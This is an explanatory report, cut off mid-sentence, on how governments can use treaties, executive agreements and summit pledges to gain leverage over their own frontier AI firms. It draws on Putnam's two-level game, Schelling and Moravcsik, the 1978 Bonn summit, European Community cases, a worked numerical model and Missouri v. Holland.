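# How governments can use international commitments to gain leverage over their own AI firms

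## What it means to use a commitment abroad as leverage at home

A government that cannot get a rule past opponents at home may first promise it to other governments, then argue at home that the country has given its word and would face consequences for breaking it. Political scientists have described this tactic in economic summits, International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans and European integration. It matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI firms or labs, have the means to resist regulation. Leverage here means the added power a government gains in a domestic dispute by making a commitment abroad.

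### The Bonn summit of 1978

The best-known example comes from economic policy. In July 1978 the leaders of seven industrial countries met in Bonn, during a weak recovery from the first oil shock. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies and so raise growth in the others. The Germans and the Japanese replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, complained about how much oil the United States imported. They reached a bargain at the summit. Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of gross national product, President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth.

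In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam found that each concession in this apparent trade had supporters in the country that made it. Officials in Schmidt's office and the Economics Ministry, along with Social Democrats and trade unionists, had argued privately in early 1978 that Germany needed a stimulus anyway. The Finance Ministry, the smaller party in the coalition, the business and banking community and especially the leaders of the central bank opposed it. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he favoured.

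In Japan, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency, some business interests and some ruling-party politicians used American pressure as one of their main arguments against the Ministry of Finance. American officials used foreign pressure in a similar way. Economic officials in the Carter administration wanted a tougher energy policy but the president's closest political aides did not, and American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

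Congress blocked the decontrol of oil prices under Nixon, Ford and Carter. In April 1979 Carter began lifting the controls by administrative action, on a gradual schedule that would bring prices to the world level by October 1981. The pledge in the G7 (1978) communiqué had set the end of 1980 as the date, so the aides who disliked the plan had won a delay. Since Carter acted administratively, the pledge seems to have given him no new legal authority. It worked as an argument inside the administration, and supporters and opponents of decontrol agree that it was central to their dispute that winter. Germany and Japan had by then done what they promised, so Carter could have kept the benefits without lifting the controls. Almost nobody in the administration treated the pledge as irrelevant, and Putnam attributes this to the political and diplomatic consequences of breaking it. He adds in a footnote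 that Carter may not have understood what the pledge would mean at home when he made it.

### A three-part test

In all three countries a faction already wanted what the foreigners were demanding, and its opponents outnumbered it. Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary for the change of policy and would not have been enough without those allies. His finding yields a test. A commitment abroad has given a government leverage at home if:

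1. the government, or a faction in it, already wanted the measure;
2. domestic opponents were blocking it;
3. the commitment changed the outcome.

If nobody in the government wanted the measure, foreigners coerced the country, and the government gained no leverage over anyone. If nobody was blocking it, there was no resistance to overcome. The third condition depends on what would have happened without the agreement, which Putnam admits is "necessarily harder to establish". He says only that the governments would very probably not have made these changes otherwise, or not on the same scale and in the same period. Part of his evidence is the judgement of insiders, who have interests of their own. An official from Japan's finance ministry, which had lost the dispute, called the result "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

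A policy can pass the test and still be unwise. Economists have argued about the Bonn package ever since. Bayne and Putnam record in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that a more austere strategy prevailed after the second oil shock.

### Who takes part when the target is a firm

At Bonn, the obstacles were mostly ministries, parties, a central bank and a legislature. For a rule on AI labs, private companies are an obstacle too, and more people influence the result. The executive negotiates abroad. The legislature decides whether to pass implementing legislation, which turns an international obligation into domestic legal duties for firms and individuals. Regulators write and enforce the detailed rules, and courts decide whether the executive or the regulator had the authority to act. Foreign governments decide whether to supply the outside pressure.

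None of these has a single will. Putnam recommended treating "the state" as a plural noun, since central decision-makers disagree on nearly every important issue. The American government's quarrel with Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, supports his point. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration divided over the company, with a senior defence official on one side and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the other. The courts have divided too. A federal court ruled in September 2026 that the Pentagon may label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), but in a separate, earlier case a judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally against the company.

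The quarrel also illustrates how a lab may lose its independence, meaning its ability to decide what it builds, releases and refuses to do, within the law and without case-by-case direction from the government. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems. A general statute narrows a lab's choices but lets it choose among those that remain, whereas an official who tells one lab what to do with one model leaves it no choice.

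Accountability is separate from independence. It is the duty of a firm or an official to explain decisions to a body that can examine them and impose sanctions. A law that requires labs to show their safety tests to an inspector who can fine them increases accountability while reducing independence only a little. A secret order to a lab reduces its independence, but may leave both the lab and the official who gave the order answerable to nobody outside the executive.

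Few governments have frontier labs of their own. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), and almost every other state uses the most capable models through programming interfaces and cloud services run by foreign firms. Companies and regulators abroad make the decisions that matter for those states. Such states are more likely to be the foreign party whose demands an American or Chinese faction can use at home than to use this kind of leverage themselves.

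### Why AI firms can resist rules

One reason is that American federal agencies are short of staff who understand AI, partly because they cannot match private pay. Officials who turn to the firms for expertise get advice shaped by the firms' interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that large technology companies have the technical and legal talent to shape a draft rule, comment on it and then litigate over what it means.

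AI companies also spend money to influence government. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the industry gave more than $180 million to political committees and groups that hide their donors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

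Firms have also told officials that heavy regulation would help China and have presented themselves as essential to national security, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents. Governments have their own reasons to listen, since they use the models. The Pentagon's search for substitutes suggests that dropping a supplier whose product already runs in classified systems is awkward, though it also suggests that a lab with competitors can be replaced. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects the problem to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, and as large investments come to depend on continued progress. Barnett considers company influence reversible but social dependence difficult to reverse.

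Even so, the firms can be beaten, and they are divided. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) follows two rival networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president and investors bankrolled one, and Anthropic's chief executive gave to the other, which says it supports tighter regulation. The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one congressional candidate in New York, then pulled back as public anger over data centres and jobs grew. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

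The split matters for the second part of the test because the AI industry as a whole may not be what is blocking a given measure. A lab that favours oversight can belong to the faction that wants the measure, much as some Japanese businesses sided with the trade ministry in 1978.

### Kinds of international commitment

International commitments differ in what they oblige a state to do and in the domestic step they need.

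| Commitment | What it obliges the state to do | Usual step at home |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Carry out the terms, as a duty under international law | Approval by the legislature (in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate), often with implementing legislation |
| Executive agreement | Ordinarily the same duty, though a US president makes the agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote | Executive action, plus a statute if the president lacks the powers to carry it out |
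| Regulators' accord | Usually nothing in law; agencies undertake to use powers they already hold | Each agency writes rules under its own statute |
| Political declaration | Nothing in law; leaders who abandon it lose credit with one another | None for the declaration itself; ordinary law-making for its contents |

The Bonn summit pledges mattered, but they belong in the last row of the table, and the leaders worded them accordingly. The German delegation said it would "propose to the legislative bodies" measures of up to 1 percent of GNP, and at the end of the communiqué the G7 leaders undertook to seek "parliamentary and public support".

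How easily opponents can stop a deal also depends on its legal form. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, observes that opposition is easiest where a parliament or the public votes directly on ratification or on implementing legislation, as with most treaties. Where the executive can act alone, opponents in parliament have to pass a law against the agreement, which is much harder than voting it down. A treaty is therefore an odd way for an American president to get around Congress. Thirty-four senators can block one, so a firm with enough allies in the Senate to stop a bill probably has enough to stop a treaty. Lighter forms of agreement avoid that vote but give the president no new legal power.

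Ordinarily, none of the four puts a duty directly on a company. A company that breaks no domestic law can ignore a declaration its government has signed. Binding the company takes a further domestic act, which the company can also fight.

### Two directions of tying hands

Writers on bargaining use "tying hands" to mean giving up freedom of action in order to bargain better. They apply the term to two manoeuvres that run in opposite directions.

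In the older sense, a leader accepts limits at home to gain leverage abroad. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Putnam quotes, noted that a negotiator often draws power from a "manifest inability to make concessions". American diplomats did this in the Panama Canal talks when they warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy sixty-seven senators.

A leader can also accept limits abroad to gain at home, and this is the strategy that could give a government power over its own AI firms. Moravcsik uses "cutting slack" to mean loosening the limits that domestic groups place on the executive, and "tying hands" to mean using limits at home to gain abroad. He thinks executives care more about cutting slack, and that in extreme cases they will welcome international restrictions on their own country, with nothing in return from other states, if the result is more autonomy at home.

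A government can try to use domestic limits as leverage abroad and a foreign commitment as leverage at home, as Carter's did. Before the summit it sent Senator Byrd to Bonn, and Carter later told Schmidt at length about his political problems. Both efforts were meant to persuade Schmidt that immediate decontrol was impossible but decontrol by 1981 was not. These domestic limits reduced what Carter had to concede abroad. His economic officials then used the foreign promise against their colleagues. The two tactics conflict somewhat, because a president who convinces foreigners that Congress will never agree also gives them a reason to doubt that he can deliver.

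### Two things that look like leverage

Some agreements only solve a problem between states. A government might have full control of its AI companies and still hesitate to slow them down, because rival states could pull ahead. Barnett gives this reason for international verification. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rests on the same reasoning, and would have the United States and China assure each other that neither they nor anyone else is advancing towards AI far beyond human ability. Such a treaty can be worth having even if it gives neither government any leverage over its own companies.

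In practice, the line between reassuring another state and gaining leverage at home is blurred. If a lab's best argument against regulation is that China will not regulate, a treaty that binds China removes that argument. The same treaty would then reassure both states and weaken domestic opposition. The test is whether a faction wanted the rule but could not get it while the lab could still make that argument.

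The other thing that can be mistaken for leverage is an excuse. Moravcsik calls it common for executives to blame unpopular policies on international constraints, "whether real or imaginary". A minister who says "our partners require it" may be describing leverage or may be avoiding blame for something that would have happened anyway. Italy's dealings with the IMF in the 1970s show how hard it can be to tell which. Putnam reads them as leverage. He argues that conservatives used the Fund's demands in 1974 and 1977 to get policies that were otherwise out of reach, so it was misleading to say that the IMF had "imposed" them. But he also cites an economist, Luigi Spaventa, who thought that the unions and the Communists favoured the austerity measures and found the Fund's demands useful in handling their own members. If Spaventa is right, there was less opposition to overcome than there seemed,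 and it is doubtful that the case meets the second part of the test.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A court ruling can establish that a treaty gave a government legal authority it had lacked. This is strong evidence about the legal route to leverage, but it reveals little about the political route that Carter's officials used. Case histories, such as those of banking, nuclear energy and chemicals, can show who wanted a rule, who blocked it and what happened after the agreement. Historians still have to guess what would have happened without the agreement.

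Statistical studies of many countries can find that policy tends to change after governments sign a commitment, but the governments that sign are often the ones already inclined to act, and no statistical correction completely removes that problem. Survey experiments avoid it by telling a random half of respondents that a policy is an international commitment and comparing the two groups' answers. This isolates the effect on respondents' opinions, but it doesn't show whether a commitment would change the vote of a senator whom an AI lab has been lobbying.

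Direct evidence on AI begins only in 2023 and covers a handful of agreements. It can show whether governments have tried the tactic and what they did at home afterwards. Draft treaties show what powers they would create over labs, but not whether any state would accept them.

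## Theory: how an agreement abroad shifts power at home

Putnam turned his account of the Bonn summit into a general model, which he called a two-level game. A leader in this game bargains at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, party figures, domestic agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A deal has to be acceptable at both tables, and a leader may lose his job at home over a concession that makes sense abroad. Most later theories of how a promise to foreigners changes a domestic dispute are extensions or criticisms of this model.

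### Win-sets

Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic step, formal or informal, that a deal between leaders needs in order to take effect. A Senate vote counts, and so does the cooperation of trade unions if an austerity programme would collapse without it. By this definition, an AI lab can have some of the power to ratify a deal without having a vote. If inspectors need help from the lab's engineers to test a model, and the engineers can stall, the lab can stop an inspection agreement from working.

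A country's win-set consists of the agreements that domestic groups with the power to block a deal would accept. These groups must accept or reject a deal as a whole, because any amendment reopens talks with the other countries. They therefore compare the deal with the reversion point, the policy that stays in force if they reject it, rather than with the rule they would have written themselves.

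Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. A small win-set strengthens a negotiator abroad, as in the Panama talks, but it carries two risks. The first is that the win-sets may not overlap at all, which is how Putnam explains the failure of the British and Argentine talks before the Falklands war. The second is that a leader may sign in good faith and then fail to deliver, which he calls involuntary defection. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along.

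A win-set is smaller when groups at home would lose little if the talks failed, because those groups are harder to please. For this reason, Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets. A two-thirds rule for ratification also shrinks the win-set, while strong party discipline enlarges it. Publicity often shrinks it by drawing in people who do not fear failure. A leader can enlarge it with favours to wavering legislators, as Carter's White House did with public works projects during the Panama Canal debate. Whether a favour moves a swing vote matters much more than its total value to the country.

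Groups that would bear concentrated costs from an agreement tend to have special influence over its ratification. AI labs fit this description well, since a testing rule would cost a few companies a great deal and benefit everyone else a little.

Disagreement at home can help the executive get the policy it prefers. Putnam shows this with a numerical example, adapted here to two AI policies, licences for labs and outside audits of them. Suppose 45 percent of legislators like licences best, then no rule, then audits. Another 45 percent like audits best, then no rule, then licences. The last 10 percent prefer audits to licences and licences to no rule. In a direct vote between the two policies, audits win by 55 to 45. But licences also win by 55 to 45 if the only alternative is no rule. An executive who favours licences can therefore get them without changing any legislator's mind, by bringing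 home a treaty that contains only licences.

### Deals that no domestic bargain could offer

A foreign agreement can also make possible a domestic bargain that was not available before, which Putnam calls synergistic linkage. In his example, a majority opposes freeing the price of oil, but some of its members would switch sides in return for more jobs in export industries. Those jobs depend on faster growth abroad, so domestic politicians cannot create them by bargaining among themselves, but a foreign government can by promising to stimulate its economy.

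A treaty that removes the labs' argument about China would work the same way. A legislator who opposed safety tests because they would help foreign labs could change her vote without changing her priorities, provided she believed the foreign government would enforce its side of the treaty.

Foreign pressure can change people's minds as well as their options, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. One German official who was slow to support the 1978 stimulus said he gave in when even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central banks, backed it. Reverberation can also be negative, when foreign pressure causes a backlash. Putnam thinks this is less common, partly because foreigners keep quiet when they expect it, and more likely when the pressure comes from a country the public sees as an adversary. If he is right, a request from Britain or Japan could help American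 supporters of an AI rule, while the same request from China could hurt them.

### Binding oneself

Much of this reasoning goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that a bargainer can gain from "the power to bind oneself". For example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and show the seller the contract. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

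Schelling applied the idea to governments that accept limits at home to gain leverage abroad. A government can also gain leverage at home by accepting limits abroad. The government is then the buyer, the lab is the seller, and the foreign government is the third party with whom the buyer has made the bet. If the lab asks for an exemption, an official can reply that the government would like to grant one but would breach the agreement by doing so.

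Schelling also noted that the seller can undermine the commitment by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons not to renegotiate. Bets with many people are harder to cancel than a bet with one. By the same reasoning, a lab would find it easier to get relief from a promise between two governments than from one among thirty, particularly if one of the two depends on the lab's products. Schelling also warned that all such tactics risk both sides binding themselves to incompatible positions.

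### Cutting slack

Moravcsik's theory of cutting slack keeps Putnam's two bargaining tables, one international and one domestic, but emphasizes gains at home, whereas most work after Putnam dealt with gains abroad. Drezner, in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions*, also complained that Putnam had said remarkably little about how leaders use international bargaining to change domestic politics.

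Moravcsik names four resources that international cooperation tends to move into the executive's hands.

**Initiative.** In foreign affairs the executive decides what to raise and when. Legislators usually see an agreement's text after negotiators have finished it, when reopening it is slow and risky. A ministry could therefore put AI safety testing on a summit's agenda even if a committee chairman at home refused to hold a hearing on it. It could also keep testing off the agenda, and an executive friendly to the labs would have good reason to do so.

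**Institutions.** The executive often has some choice over the legal form of an agreement, and can pick one that needs no legislative vote. Opponents who cannot pass a law against it can only punish the government at the next election, and few voters choose a government on one foreign policy question. A government could put AI tests into an accord among regulators that uses only the powers they already hold. The labs' allies would then need a legislative majority to overturn it.

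**Information.** People who attend the talks learn what other governments would accept, and everyone else has to rely on their account. Officials also get technical information from their foreign counterparts. AI labs start out knowing more about their models than governments do, because they built them. A government that pooled test results with other governments could depend less on what each lab chose to tell it.

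**Ideas.** Foreign endorsement gives a policy a justification beyond the wishes of one ministry. A testing rule that a dozen governments support is harder to dismiss as the personal project of a few officials. The labs can respond by appealing to national rivalry, and the theory does not show which idea would win.

### The European cases

Moravcsik tested his argument on four decisions in the history of the European Community, and chose countries for which adjustment was expensive. Of these decisions, the Treaty of Rome, which founded the Community's common market, comes closest to a case of a government overcoming its own firms. French leaders in the 1950s wanted freer trade because they thought only foreign competition would make French companies modernise. Industries that wanted protection had blocked freer trade for almost a decade. At an early meeting of ministers, 80 percent of those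 present rejected the common market.

Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in January 1956, kept the negotiations away from the economic ministries. He placed a small team of supporters in his own office and in the foreign ministry, where industry had less access. When businesses and officials sent objections, his chief of staff drafted soothing replies. The government drew attention to a separate plan for atomic energy, which the press found more interesting. It informed the heads of the main business federations but not individual industries, and one industrialist complained that they had obtained the text only days before the signing, when nobody could change it. Parliament then had to vote on the treaty as a whole, with two weeks' notice. The other five governments had ratified quickly to put pressure on France.

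The coal and steel community of 1953 helped governments close inefficient plants. Belgian leaders wanted to shrink their coal industry, but Walloon interests opposed this. The community at first brought in German money to pay for a slow adjustment, and later gave ministers someone else to blame. In 1984, after its steel subsidies had risen from about 4 billion francs a year to about 15 billion, the French government reversed its policy and asked Brussels for stricter rules. France's representative privately told the European Commission that Paris wanted to dismiss 3,000 workers in one steel district and that the Commission would have to do it. The Commission also had figures that steelmakers were required to report. French ministries had never managed to assemble experts independent of the employers, a difficulty that AI regulators share.

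In trade policy the shift of power was nearly complete. After 1961 no national parliament in the Community ratified a tariff agreement under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), at least until the Uruguay Round, which ended as Moravcsik was writing. Helmut Schmidt and the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing secretly negotiated the European Monetary System (EMS), which limited exchange-rate movements from 1979. They did not tell the head of the German central bank about their plan until the last days before the summit that endorsed it. The leaders then adopted it as a resolution, a form that needed no approval from parliaments or courts.

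These examples illustrate the mechanisms well, but their setting was unusual. Community law overrides national statutes, and national courts enforce it. Many voters also supported anything labelled "European", and they have no comparable loyalty to international AI rules. The tactic was less useful where that loyalty was weak. Nigel Lawson, then at the British Treasury, proposed joining the exchange-rate system in 1981, partly because the colleagues most likely to demand looser monetary policy were also the keenest on membership. Margaret Thatcher refused, saying it would reduce her freedom of manoeuvre.

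An up-or-down vote did not guarantee approval either. Three years before it accepted the common market, the French parliament had rejected a European defence treaty that a different prime minister supported only half-heartedly. Moravcsik adds that large groups with intense preferences and many votes, such as farmers, can usually protect themselves whatever the executive does. AI labs have intense preferences and plenty of money but few votes of their own, so their ability to protect themselves falls somewhere between that of farmers and that of the industries Mollet outmanoeuvred.

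In trade and monetary policy, small, well-organised groups compete with a public whose interest is weak and scattered. Moravcsik thinks an executive insulated by secrecy may represent that public better than an open process would. He calls the result a dilemma, because insulating the executive from lobbies also excludes parliaments. Critics later based their charge of policy laundering on this exclusion of parliaments.

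### Governments that do not trust themselves

Mollet wanted to defeat opponents he already had. Economists have studied a different problem, in which a government expects to give way at home later and accepts a limit abroad to make it harder for itself to do so.

The best-known case is again the EMS. In the 1980s several governments with a record of inflation fixed their currencies to the German mark. The rationale, which *Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?* traces to Giavazzi and Pagano (1988) among others, was that they could gain Germany's credibility by binding themselves to the policies the fixed rate required. If workers and investors believe that the government can no longer inflate, they stop demanding higher wages and interest rates to protect themselves, and inflation can be brought down with fewer job losses. For an AI rule, the corresponding belief would be that the rule will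 outlast the next election. Labs that believe this have reason to start building the tests into their work, instead of delaying and lobbying because they expect the rule to lapse.

The record of the EMS does not support the strong form of this theory. According to Moravcsik, members did not reduce inflation faster than other countries, or with smaller losses in growth and employment. For the first four years they devalued more or less when they liked. He also asks why a promise to foreigners should be more believable than an independent central bank at home. He thinks leaders had already decided on austerity and used the system to limit the political damage.

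*Can the European Monetary System Be Copied Outside Europe?* (1988) argues that the system may have had some credibility because leaving it would also have damaged other Community institutions, which depended on stable exchange rates. Countries outside Europe had no such institutions to put at risk, so the paper concludes that they could not copy the system. An AI agreement that stood alone would also lack this source of credibility. Governments could make it harder to abandon by tying it to trade or to access to advanced chips.

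A second line of work deals with lobbies directly. In the standard economic model of trade lobbying, an industry's political contributions compensate the government for the harm that a tariff does to everyone else. The government ends up at least as well off as under free trade, so it has no reason to bind itself. *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare 1996; final version 1998) adds an earlier stage to this model, in which investors who expect protection move capital into the industry before anyone bargains over the tariff. The country then has too much capital in that industry, and no lobby compensates the government for this part of the loss. A government that foresees this may prefer to commit to free trade in advance.

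The original argument is about tariffs, but it carries over to AI by analogy. If investors are confident that the government will always give in to the labs, they will build more, and the government will later face a larger industry with more to lose. A commitment is therefore worth more if it is made before the money is spent. Because data centres are going up quickly, this favours early agreements, though the best moment for some of them may have passed.

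*A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 2005) extended the model to two large countries and let lobbies influence both the agreement and the policies that follow it. In this version, if capital can move easily enough between industries, governments that care more about lobbies' contributions bind themselves more tightly, because they have the most to fear from giving in to lobbies later. They also prefer a tariff ceiling to a fixed tariff. Under a ceiling, the industry must keep paying the government not to lower the tariff, which makes the industry less attractive to investors. The AI counterpart of a tariff ceiling is a minimum standard that governments may exceed.

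Which of these theories applies depends partly on the state. Drezner suggests that leaders in centralised states, who can reverse any policy they like, use international institutions to make their promises believable, while leaders in states with many veto points use them to get past the vetoes. If so, an AI agreement would mainly help Chinese leaders make believable commitments, whereas it would mainly help an American president get around opponents. *Presidents and International Cooperation* (Pevehouse 2010) likewise suggests that American presidents have reasons to limit their own freedom of action to bargain better at home.

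### A worked example

Suppose the strictness of AI rules is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and current policy is at 20. The executive wants 70. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether a measure passes, wants 40. Each prefers the policy closest to its ideal, and the legislator votes yes if indifferent.

If the executive sends the legislature an ordinary bill, the legislator amends it to 40. The executive signs, since 40 is nearer to 70 than 20 is.

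Now suppose a foreign partner will sign any treaty the executive proposes, and the legislature cannot amend it. Rejection leaves policy at 20, which is 20 points from the legislator's ideal. A treaty at 60 is also 20 points away, so the legislator accepts anything up to 60. The executive gains 20 points over the bill, even though the legislator's preferences haven't changed.

Suppose next that rejection itself hurts the legislator as much as another 10 points would, perhaps because an ally retaliates against an industry in her district. She is now willing to accept a rule 30 points from her ideal, and the executive gets its full 70. The general formula is

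ceiling = legislator's ideal + (legislator's ideal − current policy) + cost of rejection.

A benefit that comes only with the treaty, as in synergistic linkage, enters the sum in the same way as a cost of rejection.

If lobbying by the labs persuades the legislator that 25 is strict enough, and rejection still costs 10, the ceiling falls from 70 to 40. A partner that insists on 55 then gets no deal unless the executive raises the cost of rejection to 25. Because the legislator's ideal appears twice in the formula, each point the labs take off it lowers the treaty's ceiling by two points but lowers an ordinary bill by only one.

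| Situation | Strictest treaty the legislator accepts | Result with a treaty | Result without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection costs nothing | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Rejection costs 10 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Rejection costs 10; lobbying has moved the legislator to 25 | 40 | 40, or no deal if the partner insists on 55 | 25 |
| Rejection costs 10; the executive can already impose 65 by order | 75 | 70 | 65 |
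| Rejection costs 10; the legislator can reject the treaty and pass her own bill | 50 | 50 | 40 |

An executive that can already impose a strictness of 65 by order gains only 5 points of strictness from the treaty. It might still want the treaty to make the rules last longer, because a successor can cancel an order more easily than a treaty.

The last row matters most for legislatures that can act on their own. The legislator accepts a treaty at 70 because she believes the alternative is 20. If she can reject it and pass a bill at 40, her favourite policy, she will accept a stricter treaty only to avoid the harm that rejection would cause. If rejection would cause no harm, the treaty cannot move policy past 40. The tactic therefore needs something to keep the milder bill from reaching a vote, such as a hostile committee chairman or a crowded calendar.

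Implementing legislation raises a similar problem. Suppose the treaty passes at 60 but needs a statute, which legislators can amend. The pivotal legislator will cut the statute back to 40 unless she would lose at least 20 points by breaking the treaty. After the American Selling Price affair, Congress dealt with this problem in trade policy through a 1974 law that guaranteed future trade agreements a vote without amendments. Congress would have to give up its right to amend in the same way for AI agreements.

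The requirement that two-thirds of the US Senate approve a treaty can eliminate the advantage. Suppose a bill's passage depends on a legislator at 40, but a treaty needs the vote of a less enthusiastic senator at 30. If rejecting the treaty carries no penalty, the most that senator will accept is 30 + 10, or 40, which the bill would have achieved anyway.

All these numbers are invented, and real AI policy cannot be reduced to one scale, because a rule can be strict about testing and lax about release. The model shows which facts would have to hold for the tactic to work, but it cannot prove that a government used the tactic in a particular case. A treaty at 60 might pass because the legislator feared the consequences of rejecting it, or because foreign experts persuaded her that 60 was right, and an outsider who saw only the vote could not tell which. Schelling warned that an observer can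 seldom say with confidence whether someone used a bargaining tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

### The conditions

Taken together, the models imply that a commitment abroad should give a government leverage over its AI firms when:

1. the officials who control the negotiation want stricter rules than the legislature would write, and cannot impose them alone;
2. a foreign government wants, or will accept, a rule inside the range that domestic opponents can be brought to accept;
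3. legislators must vote for or against the whole deal, including the law that carries it out;
4. rejection leaves the old policy in place and does not lead to a milder bill;
5. rejection, or a later breach, is costly to the people with the power to block, and not just to the country in general;
6. the firms cannot persuade the foreign government to soften the rule or to excuse a breach.

The government needs the first condition to have anything to gain and the second to have a deal at all. The other four are matters of degree, and serious consequences for rejecting the deal can make up for an unhelpful procedure.

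### A divided executive

The worked example assumes that the executive has a single ideal. A real executive includes some officials who prefer 70 and others who prefer 30, so the model's result depends on who negotiates. An official who prefers 30 could use the same procedure to obtain a weak rule. A legislator who prefers 40 would accept a treaty that set the rule at 30 and prohibited stricter national laws if the only alternative were 20.

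The chief negotiator can also refuse a deal that the country would ratify. Putnam cites evidence that in 1919 about 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted those reservations too, but President Wilson refused. A head of government who sides with the labs can likewise veto an AI agreement, however large the majority that supports it.

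Division within a government may also help, because a ministry that loses arguments in cabinet can look for allies among its foreign counterparts, as supporters of stimulus in Germany did before the Bonn summit. This helps the side that attends the talks. Drezner expects repeated use of international institutions to strengthen those who propose policy and weaken those who ratify it, because the proposers cast the country's votes there and deal with the institution every day. If so, a labour or consumer ministry that has no seat at AI summits would lose influence, as would the legislature.

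### Whether rejection costs anything

The result in the example depends largely on how much harm would follow from rejecting the agreement. Legislators have the most reason to be sceptical of estimates of this harm, because the executive benefits from exaggerating it and labs can hire people to say there would be none.

Small countries with open economies have more to lose from offending their partners than large, self-sufficient ones. This makes the theory harder to apply to AI, because the United States and China have most of the frontier labs and are also the hardest countries for others to punish. A French or Canadian minister could truthfully say that their country has too much to lose by staying out of an agreement. An American official who said the same would be less convincing, unless the agreement gave the United States something it could not get alone, such as limits on Chinese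 labs.

Drezner observes that the domestic calculation also changes once an agreement is in force, when threats to leave it are often not credible. Divided powers make a commitment hard to reverse as well as hard to start. A government might therefore do better with a modest agreement that enters into force and grows than with an ambitious one that the legislature can reject with few consequences.

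### Firms at the talks

The most serious objection is that the firms will also take part in the international negotiations. In Putnam's model, the chief negotiator is the only formal link between domestic and international negotiations. He acknowledged that this was a simplification, and that the same multinational company may advise governments on both sides, as happens in negotiations over mining concessions. Technical AI standards have low visibility and governments meet often to discuss them, which are the conditions under which Putnam thought the simplification most misleading.

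A lab with customers and offices in many countries can lobby its own legislature to accept only weaker rules and lobby the foreign government to demand less. It can also offer both of them technical advice that they cannot easily get elsewhere. The resulting agreement might set a maximum for regulation where officials had wanted a minimum, and the government would then be bound by terms that favour the firms. Such a treaty would be harder to repeal than a bad statute, because other states would have to consent.

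The reply is that officials usually decide who takes part in the talks. Mollet kept individual industries out until the text was final, although they had been strong enough to block freer trade for years. But Moravcsik makes officials' privileged access to negotiations one of the conditions of his theory, and says that groups with a formal role or continuous contact may gain more from international talks than they would at home. His cases therefore support the reply only for governments that can negotiate without the firms' help. That is harder in AI than it was with coal, because the labs run the systems that negotiators want to inspect.

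Not every lab at the talks would oppose a strict rule. A lab that already runs expensive tests may want an agreement that makes its competitors do the same. It would probably ask for the tests it already runs, so the officials would get a strict rule but give up some control over its content.

Lobbying over an agreement's text does not have to defeat the agreement's purpose. In the two-country model of Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, industries lobby both before and after the agreement, and governments still lower trade barriers, with an immediate cut followed by gradual ones. Owners who cannot quickly move their capital out of a protected industry will pay to keep its protection for the next few years, but not for the distant future, because they expect to have moved their capital by then. For AI, this would favour an agreement whose requirements tighten on a fixed schedule. The comparison fails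 for a company that has no other business to move into. A chip owner can rent the same chips to someone else, but a lab that exists to build the most capable models has as much reason to fight a limit that begins in ten years as one that begins tomorrow.

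## Court rulings: when a treaty gives a government legal power it lacked

Putnam and Moravcsik wrote mainly about votes and persuasion. A treaty can also change what the law allows a government to do, and courts that rule on this have to give their reasons. The clearest example is an American case about migratory birds.

### Missouri v. Holland

In 1913 Congress passed an act limiting when hunters could shoot migratory birds and how many each could kill. The Supreme Court read federal powers narrowly at the time, and in 1896 it had upheld state control over wild game. Even the act's supporters doubted whether it was constitutional. According to Princeton University's annotated edition of *Missouri v. Holland*, Senator Elihu Root suggested making a treaty on the subject first. Shortly before a federal district judge struck down the act, the Senate asked the administration to negotiate such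 a treaty.

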